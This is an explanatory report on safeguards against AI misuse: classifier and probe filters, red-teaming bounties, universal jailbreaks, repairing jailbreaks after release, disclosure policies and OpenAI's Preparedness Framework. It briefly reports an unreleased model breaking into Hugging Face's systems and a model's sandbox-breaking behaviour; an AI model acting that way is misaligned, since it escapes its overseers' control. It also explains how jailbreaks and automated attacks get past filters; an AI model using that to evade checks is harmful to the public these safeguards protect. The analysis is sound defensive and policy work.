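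Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the request. This roughly halved the rate at which red-teamers found high-risk vulnerabilities, but the safeguards used 50% more compute. To reduce this, the researchers added a classifier that needs less compute, which screens every exchange first and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. A false alarm in the first classifier uses some extra compute but does not block the user, so they could make it very sensitive.

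In the final version, a linear probe screens traffic first. The protected model computes a large set of internal numbers, called activations, as it writes. The probe takes a weighted sum of them at each token, z = W·ψ + b, where ψ stands for the activations and the researchers learn the weights W and the constant b from examples. They average the result over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not trigger the probe. Because the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange classifier also scores the exchange, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores (0.55 for the probe, 0.45 for the classifier). About 5.5 per cent of traffic reaches this second stage.

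Combining the probe with the exchange classifier also improves robustness, apparently because the two miss different attacks. Their scores were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and the pair that included the probe stopped more attacks.

The researchers compared four versions of the system.

| System | Compute cost, first generation = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Found per 1,000 red-teaming queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
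|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, as retested | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, with rewards of up to $35,000. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no jailbreak that produced answers to all eight questions at half detail. The refusal rate of 0.05 per cent comes from a shadow deployment, in which the system rated a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025 without acting on it. Anthropic estimates that applying the system to Claude Opus 4 would add roughly 1 per cent to compute.

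The saving in compute is large and well supported, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the first generation's rate, red-teamers would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries. Even with no improvement, they would have had about a 12 per cent chance of finding no more than one, assuming the discoveries were independent. The red-teaming campaigns also differed in their questions, rewards and the model being protected.

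The fall in refusals is also smaller than it looks. Anthropic reports an 87 per cent drop by comparing the new rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent in the 2025 study. The drop is about a third when compared with the 0.073 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own implementation of the old design. Both intermediate versions had lower refusal rates than the final one.

### The price of false positives

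Even a very low false-positive rate affects many people when a service is large. Suppose a company handles ten million conversations a day, of which 100 are real attempts to get help with a weapon. Its classifier scores every conversation, and the company blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more dangerous conversations and more harmless ones. In the table below, the first two false-positive rates are the figures Anthropic gave for its second- and first-generation classifiers, and all the other numbers are invented.

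| Threshold | False-positive rate | Harmless conversations blocked | Dangerous conversations blocked | Dangerous conversations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.05% | 5,000 | 80 | 20 |
| Medium | 0.38% | 38,000 | 95 | 5 |
| Low | 2% | 200,000 | 99 | 1 |

At the medium threshold, the company blocks 38,000 harmless conversations a day, or 400 for every dangerous one, because harmless conversations are so much more common. Moving from the high threshold to the medium one stops 15 more dangerous conversations, but blocks 2,200 more harmless ones for each. Moving from medium to low stops only four more, and blocks another 40,500 harmless ones for each. Whether the extra blocking is justified depends on how much harm one missed conversation could do, which nobody can estimate with any precision. A lower threshold may also do little against a good jailbreak, since the attacker has designed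 it to get a low score.

False positives affect some users more than others. If 2 per cent of conversations are about chemistry or biology, and these include all the false positives, an average rate of 0.38 per cent means a rate of 19 per cent for those conversations. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions than for general traffic.

Anthropic accepted many more false positives in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with a wide safety margin around dangerous requests. It said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05 per cent for Sonnet 4.5, because a session can contain many requests, the Fable safeguards also cover cyberattacks, and the Fable figure includes correct blocks. Anthropic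 passes blocked requests to an older model, so users usually get a weaker answer instead of none.

Since then the company has tried to block less. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on that model's system card (the test report released with a new model), Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the rate of classifier triggers on one benchmark had fallen from 42 to 5 per cent, with little change in measured robustness. Anthropic later gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5.

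Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55 per cent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Blocks fell by about 60 per cent in cybersecurity and 40 per cent in biology. If those were the only two categories, roughly three in four of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. Fable's classifiers still block most biology research tasks.

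Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. This is possible if the new classifiers are better at distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones, which would improve every row of the table above. But a company could also reduce blocks by raising the threshold for blocking, which would let more attacks through. Fewer blocks are therefore progress only if tests show that the safeguards are still as robust, and so far only Anthropic has said that they are.

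A higher false-positive rate is easier to accept when a flag does not block anyone. Since June 2026, Anthropic has had its newer models assess many conversations for signs of misuse just after answering. BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that on Fable 5 this caught 78 per cent of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flagged, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. In the invented example, that rate would flag about 100,000 harmless conversations every day. This would be hard to defend if each flag blocked a conversation, but it may be workable for choosing which conversations to look at more closely.

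### How far the results support the promise

A low average success rate does not rule out a universal jailbreak. If testers try 1,000 techniques on ten questions each and 4.4 per cent of the attempts succeed, every technique might work occasionally, in which case a novice would struggle to get through a long project. But the average would be the same if 44 techniques worked every time and the rest never did, and an attacker would need only one of the 44. Sharma and colleagues therefore checked each technique separately, but they could check only the techniques they had thought to include.

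None of the 183 bounty participants found a universal jailbreak. If each had had an independent 1.6 per cent chance of finding one, there would still have been a 5 per cent chance that they all failed, so the result is evidence against chances much higher than 1.6 per cent. But a 1 per cent chance, say, is still plausible, and at that rate a hundred similar attackers would more likely than not include one who succeeds.

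Different attackers may also succeed where the participants failed. When Cunningham and colleagues tested the version with two classifiers in sequence, nobody in the bounty found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions. But according to a footnote in their paper, expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final version has since done better in the bounty than that one did, but bounty testing had already missed jailbreaks that other attackers found.

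Hours of human effort are also becoming a less useful measure because automated systems, such as Anthropic's own, can now find weaknesses in the classifiers. And a funded group could easily supply the 27 or 30 hours that skilled people needed for some of the attacks above.

In all these tests, an answer passes if it contains enough of what an unguarded model would have written, whether or not it would help anyone make a weapon. This can overstate the danger, since Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful bounty reports mostly exploited the marking scheme, for instance with very long answers full of tangential detail. It can also understate the danger if a single answer removes the main obstacle to a project. The tests therefore measure fairly well whether attackers can get answers consistently, which is the criterion in the ASL-3 standard, but measure only indirectly how much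 those answers would help.

The evidence that the filter stops attackers is strongest for the person Anthropic had in mind when it set the ASL-3 threshold, someone with a basic technical education who has to find a jailbreak alone. Such a person would probably fail to get past the second-generation filter, or give up. The evidence is much weaker for a team that can hire specialists, and there is little evidence that the filter would stop someone who gets a finished jailbreak from the person who found it.

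## Finding and repairing jailbreaks after release

Once someone shares a working jailbreak, protection depends on how soon the company finds and blocks it. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard requires both a filter that resists attack and, separately, this kind of repair.

Repair has four stages. The company first has to learn that the jailbreak exists. It then judges how much dangerous help the jailbreak unlocks, since it can't treat every report as an emergency. Next, it trains a classifier to recognise the attack or changes the safeguards in some other way. Finally, it has to check that variants fail before it considers the jailbreak closed, because an attacker whose prompt stops working will probably try altering it. Researchers can study the training and the checking in experiments. Learning of a jailbreak depends more on monitoring, and on whether the people who find jailbreaks have a safe way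 and a reason to report them.

### Repair from a few examples

*Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024) reports the first systematic test of repair. The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, tested how well a company could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a handful of examples. They took this approach because fixed defences had a poor record. Attackers had publicly broken even some of the strongest within hours of release, and a decade of similar research on image recognition had made limited progress.

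The benchmark RapidResponseBench covers six jailbreak techniques. For each one, it includes examples for the defender to learn from, new attacks that use the same technique, and attacks that use an altered version the defender has never seen. The defence was a classifier that checked requests to GPT-4o or one of two smaller open models. The researchers also counted how many harmless WildChat requests the system refused after each repair.

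One successful jailbreak is too little to train a classifier on, so Peng and colleagues had a language model write imitations of it aimed at other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts for each technique. They call this jailbreak proliferation. They then compared five ways of using the results, from automatically written text-matching rules to retraining the classifier on the original jailbreak, the imitations and harmless requests.

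Retraining worked best. After the defender saw one example of each technique, the attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same kind and more than 15 on altered versions. Refusals of harmless requests hardly rose, though the researchers caution that this may be partly because the classifier had probably never trained on WildChat, so retraining also taught it what ordinary requests look like. The text-matching rules did well against the same techniques but much worse against altered ones, presumably because they matched the attack's wording more than its method.

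Much of the benefit came from the imitations. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the observed examples alone, about 12 per cent of attacks still succeeded across both kinds of test. With the full set of imitations, this fell to about 1.3 per cent. Using a more capable model to write the imitations also helped, but less consistently.

The smaller reduction, on altered versions, probably better predicts how well real attackers would do. If a technique had always worked before the repair, a 15-fold reduction would leave the altered version working about 6 or 7 per cent of the time. Someone who made 20 independent attempts at that rate would have roughly a 75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, although each failed attempt would also give the company's monitors a chance to detect them.

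Real attackers may do better than this, because the researchers chose the altered versions in advance, while a real attacker could study the repaired filter and design something to get past it. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a company's rapid response works might exploit its weaknesses. Their benchmark also leaves out the hardest part, which is recognising a successful jailbreak in the company's records some time after the model has answered. It assumes that the company can do this and does not measure how long it takes.

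### Automatic detection and a system in use

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tried to automate detection, working with Transurban, a toll-road company whose customer assistant runs on a language model. They first showed that a fixed filter can fail badly on unfamiliar attacks. Llama Guard, a widely used classifier, blocked 72 per cent of a set of plainly worded harmful requests, but 50, 20 and 12 per cent when the researchers disguised the same requests with three jailbreak techniques.

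AdaptiveGuard looks for requests unlike anything in its training data. It converts each request x into a list of numbers f(x), which can be treated as a position in space, and measures the distance to the average position of the safe examples and of the unsafe ones:

d_c(x) = √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)]

Here μ_c is the average position of class c, safe or unsafe, and Σ measures how much the training examples vary in each direction. A gap counts for more in a direction where the examples vary little. If x is further than a set threshold from both classes, the system treats it as a possible new attack and updates itself. In the researchers' tests, AdaptiveGuard flagged 95.5 per cent of unfamiliar jailbreaks, and 96.8 per cent of its flags were correct. It needed a median of two updates to reach its best defence against a new attack, though the hardest attack took 38.

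This method finds requests that look strange, but a dangerous request can look ordinary. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AdaptiveGuard on six new threats as a comparison for its own system. AdaptiveGuard's detector flagged nothing from two of them, both forms of misinformation in plain language, so it never learned to block them. It flagged only 20 to 60 per cent of the other four. The researchers had an interest in beating AdaptiveGuard, but the result is what one would expect from how AdaptiveGuard works. A gradual series of normal-sounding biology questions would presumably be hard for it to detect too.

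Ming and colleagues' system has updated a filter sold by Sangfor, a Chinese security company, since April 2026. Sangfor's staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples of it. The system then writes about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, concentrates on those the current filter gets wrong, and retrains the filter.

Before a new version goes into use, it must score at least 95 on the new threat and lose no more than 5 points on any earlier one. The researchers use the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 100. They also tested the final version on attacks they had rebuilt from three published papers and never used in training, and it scored between 92 and 97. That is stronger evidence of how well it detects variants than a test on Sangfor's own traffic would be.

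The system takes 16 hours to make a repair, or 24 if the filter needs an extra round of training, with about two hours of human work. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. Staff took over the other one, an attack in a language with little training data, after the system failed twice to fix it.

Sangfor made these measurements itself, and the threats included gambling and political misinformation but no weapons. The system also handles only single requests or single exchanges, whereas a weapons project would probably need many. The 16 hours begin when staff take up a threat, so they exclude any time it went unnoticed. Part of that delay is deliberate, because Sangfor requires a person to confirm each threat. Otherwise, an attacker could feed the system false examples and corrupt what it learns.

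None of this work covers how to judge how serious a jailbreak is, though Anthropic has tried to measure this directly. Its ASL-3 safeguards report includes preliminary results from an uplift trial that used a recently discovered jailbreak, along with an assessment of the company's rapid response.

### Why detection time matters

A rough calculation shows how the stages fit together. Let r be the number of successful misuses per day while a jailbreak works, T_d the days until the company detects it, and T_r the days from detection to repair. The exposure, meaning the expected number of successful misuses before the jailbreak stops working, is

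exposure = r × (T_d + T_r)

All the figures in this table are invented.

| Case | Misuses per day | Days to detect | Days to repair | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow detection, slow repair | 2 | 30 | 6 | 72 |
| Slow detection, fast repair | 2 | 30 | 1 | 62 |
| Fast detection, slow repair | 2 | 5 | 6 | 22 |
| Fast detection, fast repair | 2 | 5 | 1 | 12 |

If detection takes 30 days, cutting the repair from six days to one reduces exposure by 14 per cent. Detecting the jailbreak after five days instead of 30 reduces it by 69 per cent, even with a six-day repair. Sangfor's system saves at most about three days compared with manual work, which would make little difference to an attack that had gone unnoticed for a month.

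Repair time matters more once somebody publishes a jailbreak. Misuse might then rise to 100 cases a day, but the company would probably hear of the jailbreak within a day. If the repair took six days, there would be 700 cases in total, most of them during the repair. A one-day repair would reduce the total to 200.

A company can shorten this period by restricting the model while it works on a proper fix. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it can quickly withdraw a model version worldwide or limit what a model can do, and that it had done so when an update made GPT-4o too flattering. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported that it could return to an earlier version everywhere within 12 hours and had tested this. Going back to an older model helps only if the jailbreak doesn't work on it or the model is too weak to help an attacker much.

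The formula also assumes that a repair ends the misuse. If variants of the jailbreak instead allowed misuse to continue at a fifteenth of the old rate, the table's example would include about four more misuses in the 30 days after the repair, a third of the total exposure in the best case.

A larger problem is that the formula counts every successful misuse equally. Anthropic's threat model for biological weapons assumes that an attacker needs help many times over a long period. If a project takes six months and the company fixes the jailbreak after 36 days, the attacker loses access and has to find another way to get help. Even the slowest case in the table might then be fast enough.

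But repairing the filter can't take back an answer that has already solved the problem somebody was stuck on. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response alone may be inadequate where a single output can directly cause substantial harm. If one successful misuse in 10,000 led to a biological attack, even the best case in the table, with 12 misuses, would mean about a 0.12 per cent chance of an attack from a single jailbreak. A company might tolerate that chance of a small fraud, but hardly of an event that could kill as many people as a pandemic.

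The exposure is zero if the company finds the jailbreak before anyone misuses it. Peng and colleagues expect monitoring to find jailbreaks in time more often if most people who discover them mean no harm and use methods similar to those of malicious users. It would also help if attackers tried their techniques on trivial requests first. Companies can't rely on either condition, so they also pay outsiders to look for jailbreaks.

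### The biology bounties

OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 in July for the first single prompt that got a model to answer ten biology and chemistry questions, starting from an empty conversation. A team that needed several prompts could win $10,000. When OpenAI (2025) repeated the offer for GPT-5 in August, the prompt also had to avoid triggering moderation. The company accepted applications for only three weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the test to five questions the following April.

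These bounties were tied to particular models and dates, so someone who found a jailbreak at another time had no programme to send it to. In July, OpenAI largely fixed this by making the bounty a continuous private programme for GPT-5.6 and later models (*Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026). It also doubled the main reward to $50,000. The programme stopped covering GPT-5.5 at the end of that month.

The main prize still requires a universal jailbreak. Under the GPT-5.5 terms, this meant one prompt that worked on every question, and OpenAI could decide whether to pay smaller amounts for partial success. A technique that needs some adjustment for each question might earn much less, although it could be almost as useful to a patient attacker.

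Anthropic has run its bounties through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes. The bounty described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* covered classifiers that Anthropic had not yet deployed, so a successful attack would have put nobody at risk. Under the terms in *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic accepts only jailbreaks of the Constitutional Classifiers and pays more for those that elicit more detailed and accurate answers, according to an internal grading scheme.

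Both companies require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic's forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's express consent, even after it has fixed them, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

Rich Barton-Cooper of MATS, a non-profit that supports AI safety research, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, argue that these terms protect the companies' reputations more than the public. Researchers who don't want to sign, or whom the company doesn't accept, have no safe way to report a weapons jailbreak directly. Those who do sign may never be able to tell anyone else about the jailbreak, and the agreements don't clearly allow them to warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

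Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that the companies themselves grade the reports, by standards outsiders can't see. A company that likes to say its model withstood outside testing has a reason to rate a successful attack as minor. In Gleave's experience with FAR.AI's testing, developers listen, but they dispute how serious a finding is and decide alone when to act on it. Both critics have found jailbreaks or led teams that did, so they would benefit from looser terms. They have also used these reporting channels, which few other critics have.

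### Companies that exclude jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreak reports. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now called SpaceXAI) explicitly exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. These programmes cover conventional problems such as stolen data or access to another user's account.

Google says a disclosure programme isn't the right solution for jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave used one to mark an answer as unsafe, they received no acknowledgement. The other was a form for reporting unlawful content, with a warning that Google might take no action. Neither tool let them describe the method they had used to get the answer.

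They reply to Google that a company can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Peng and colleagues' results support this for a filter, at least against the techniques in their benchmark. Google may still be right that making the model itself resistant will take years. But slow repair is a reason for a company to hear about jailbreaks early, so Google's argument is a better reason to make modest promises about fixes than to have no channel for reporting dangerous jailbreaks. One flagged conversation might be enough to start a repair, if somebody at Google noticed it among the other complaints.

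xAI gives an email address for problems with its models. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is one person's account of one report, and xAI may have acted on it without telling him. From the outside, though, a company that repairs a jailbreak silently looks the same as one that ignores it, and the next person to find one has less reason to write.

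Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits is one reason companies don't reply to jailbreak reports. A company that acknowledges a report creates a record that it knew of the danger, and someone harmed later could use that record to argue that the company was negligent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer no direct evidence that this is why xAI didn't reply.

### Anthropic's open channel for cyber jailbreaks

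In July 2026, Anthropic adopted much more open terms for reporting cyber jailbreaks, inviting security researchers to submit potential ones in Claude Fable 5 through HackerOne. Quartz (2026) reported the plan as Anthropic brought the model back. The company had suspended access on government orders after a reported jailbreak, and it patched the model before restoring access.

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can use Anthropic's channel for reporting jailbreaks without signing an NDA. Researchers can publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and can report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, so the channel may attract fewer people than a bounty would.

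Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that Anthropic opened this channel because of outside pressure, and that the severity of the risk doesn't explain why biology has stricter terms. The timing supports them, but there are also reasons to treat biology and cybersecurity differently. Security researchers have disclosed software flaws under agreed rules for decades, and a software company can often remove a published flaw with an update, whereas no update can remove people's vulnerability to a virus.

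### The case for confidentiality

Keeping a jailbreak secret until it is repaired is easy to defend. If a researcher publishes a working jailbreak, any reader can use it until the company responds, and the answers it produced may themselves be dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and advise against posting a powerful jailbreak on social media.

Labs may also have reason to keep a jailbreak secret after repairing it. When a software company fixes a flaw, the old attack usually stops working on updated machines. Retraining a classifier only makes a jailbreak less likely to succeed, and in Peng and colleagues' test it was far less effective against altered versions. Publishing a full description of a repaired jailbreak therefore gives attackers a good starting point, and the same jailbreak may still work on another company's model.

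If a weakness is kept secret permanently, other developers can't repair it in their own models, and governments and users can't judge how often safeguards fail or how fast companies respond. Strict terms may also drive away the people the company most wants to hear from. In an online discussion of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, one reader said the work was well within their interests but the NDA was a lot to ask. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic itself has written that without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

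Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that NDAs cover harmful answers and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is repaired or a set waiting period ends. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected companies. This would withhold most of what an unskilled attacker needs. A skilled attacker might still learn where to look from a general description, so the waiting period for biology would probably have to be longer than the few months that were customary for software.

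### Sharing reports between companies

A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. If one company repairs it in a day but tells nobody, other companies' models may stay vulnerable until those companies detect it themselves.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities relevant to national security or public safety. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found the details of how they use the agreement unclear, and saw no public evidence that xAI systematically shared such information with other companies. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still asking the members to publish how much they use it.

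*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 AI flaw-reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. It found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

The systems also collect different information. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Developers told the researchers they need to know which version of a model the reporter used and how they accessed it, but most forms collected only the model's name. Only two had a field for whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to, which a company would need to know to judge how urgent a repair is. Filling in separate forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre,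 2026).

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to take over this work. It would accept reports year-round from people whose identity it had checked, and grade them by one public standard, with specialists judging the dangerous answers. It would then notify all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited period of secrecy while the companies made repairs. Afterwards it would help the researcher publish, pay them a reward from a company-funded pool, and release statistics on the number and severity of jailbreaks received and how long each company took to fix them. The exposure formula uses these repair times, which outsiders mostly have to guess today.

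A clearinghouse for jailbreaks would be modelled on CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated repairs of software flaws between companies since 1988. Its job would be harder in one respect, because it would hold methods for getting weapons advice from several companies' models, including some methods the companies had not yet blocked, and so would be an obvious target for theft. It would also depend on companies agreeing to let an outside body grade their failures.

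FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that Longpre and colleagues released in July 2026, lets someone describe a flaw once and send the report to many organisations. The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it. The tool then shows only the relevant questions, six of which are compulsory. It produces a report in a standard format that other software can read, and suggests recipients based on the affected models.

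The reporter can download the report without sending it anywhere, and the tool doesn't store a copy, which reduces the danger of theft. But each additional recipient of a biology jailbreak is another place it could leak from. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could abuse the sending function unless the system controls who has access.

Staff at CERT/CC, one of the recipients, review reports from FLARE-AI and arrange disclosure with the affected companies when they think it's warranted, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. This comes close to the coordination that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want. FLARE-AI itself doesn't pay researchers, grade jailbreaks by a common standard or require companies to respond.

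The tool launched as a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on its design, but that is a much smaller commitment than acting on the reports. Longpre and colleagues asked security researchers to test early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, then used their comments to improve the form. They have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

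## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the time the company takes to patch a new jailbreak as one of several kinds of evidence that a dangerous model is safe enough to release. In July 2026, OpenAI applied the framework to GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model it had released by then. OpenAI released the model even though testers at AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of their tests.

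### What High and Critical require

The framework concerns "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The table gives the thresholds for the two areas that involve misuse.

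| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known or new biological one without human help when connected to the right equipment |
| Cyber | Removes bottlenecks to attacking at scale, e.g. by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a stated goal |

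OpenAI has no thresholds for nuclear and radiological weapons and treats them as a subject for research. It argues that the expertise needed for a nuclear weapon is classified and that the materials are hard to get.

OpenAI compares the help a model gives with biological and chemical weapons to the help available from tools in 2021. This baseline is fixed, so a model doesn't drop below the High threshold just because search engines and rival models have improved since then.

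Before OpenAI deploys a model that reaches High, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At Critical, it must also have them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In 2025, OpenAI had not yet specified the Critical safeguards, and it promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had.

### Three ways to show that safeguards are sufficient

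OpenAI can make three kinds of claim about its safeguards against misuse. A robustness claim is that users can't get dangerous help from the model because it refuses and resists jailbreaks. A usage monitoring claim is that the model sometimes gives this help, but OpenAI catches the people misusing it before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. A trust-based access claim is that OpenAI gives the model only to people who won't use it to cause that harm.

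OpenAI must cover every plausible known route to severe harm with at least one of these claims. A working jailbreak therefore doesn't defeat its case if monitoring would stop the person using it. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard was stricter in this respect because it required the company to meet both red-teaming and monitoring criteria.

The framework gives non-binding examples of tests for each claim. For robustness, OpenAI might measure how much effort red-teamers need, or how many jailbreaks turned up in earlier deployments. For monitoring, it might measure how many harmful exchanges the monitors catch, how long a patch takes, and how many new accounts a tester can open without detection.

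OpenAI's staff choose how to measure each safeguard and set a threshold it must meet. They then write a Safeguards Report, which identifies the routes to harm, matches safeguards to each, and assesses the remaining risk and the limits of the evidence. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 text, objects that the framework sets no level of assurance and so "isn't much of a commitment". That seems a fair reading of the text, because OpenAI sets the thresholds case by case and need not publish them.

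### Who decides, and the clause on rivals

The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, reviews the Safeguards Report. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests or recommend stronger safeguards. OpenAI's chief executive, or a person he designates, appoints the group's members for one-year terms and makes the final decision, without the group if necessary. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

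OpenAI may also weaken its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information showing this. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when OpenAI introduced it.

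The clause is defensible because strict safeguards protect few people if a rival's model already gives attackers the same help. But it compares OpenAI's safeguards with the rival's, so OpenAI could weaken its own again each time the rival did. Only OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk would stop the decline.

Even without the clause, the advisory group considers the risk that other companies' models already create whenever it assesses a deployment. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce how much weight the group gave this risk. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its published account of the GPT-5.6 safeguards.

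### The version in force

The framework's second version, dated 15 April 2025, appears to be the latest that OpenAI has published. In May 2026, the company issued a separate document on how it complies with new laws, and said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had evidence that another model, Astra, might be Critical in cyber. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework" to set out its practices for documenting the safety of training runs. On 18 November, OpenAI published a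 further account of its methods, *Managing frontier AI risk*. Until a new version of the Preparedness Framework appears, the 2025 text is the standard by which outsiders can judge both GPT-5.6 and Astra.

### The preview of GPT-5.6

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6, a family of three models made up of Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the US government asked the company to start with a small group of trusted partners, and OpenAI told the government who they were. The Stack cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners had access through Amazon's cloud service. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a short-term step but objected to making it the norm, because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. The government also intervened that summer over a rival model,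 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

OpenAI treated all three models as High for biological and chemical weapons and for cyber. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the several layers of safeguards the company put around them.

The innermost layer is refusal training. On a set of severe biology prompts, Sol gave a safe answer 94.3 per cent of the time, slightly less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5 (95.8 per cent). But it wrongly refused only about 1 per cent of harmless biology requests, compared with 8 per cent for GPT-5.5. *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that without the outer safeguards Sol occasionally gave potentially hazardous information, such as an analysis of the pandemic potential of different viral mutations. The outer layers are therefore needed to block hazardous answers that refusal training does not prevent.

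Sol and Terra have a new layer of classifiers that read the model's internal activations, much as Anthropic's linear probe does. If the activations suggest that the model is about to write something harmful, the system pauses the answer for a separate check, then either resumes or stops it.

Another system scans conversations with all three models in two steps. A fast classifier picks out those about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A slower model, trained to reason about OpenAI's safety rules, then identifies which kind of threat, if any, an answer falls under and blocks high-risk answers. OpenAI also looks for patterns across an account's conversations and may restrict or ban the user. Vetted biologists and security professionals can apply for trusted access, which loosens some blocks but keeps the monitoring.

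OpenAI tested the two-step system on difficult examples that specialists had checked. It caught 94.8 per cent of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6 per cent of the cyber ones. The earlier *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) gave a cyber figure of 81.6 per cent. OpenAI did not publish a false-positive rate with these results, which makes it hard to interpret its claim that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Part of the increase may come from blocking more requests that only resemble dangerous ones, and OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards get in the way of some legitimate users.

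### Why universal jailbreaks matter most

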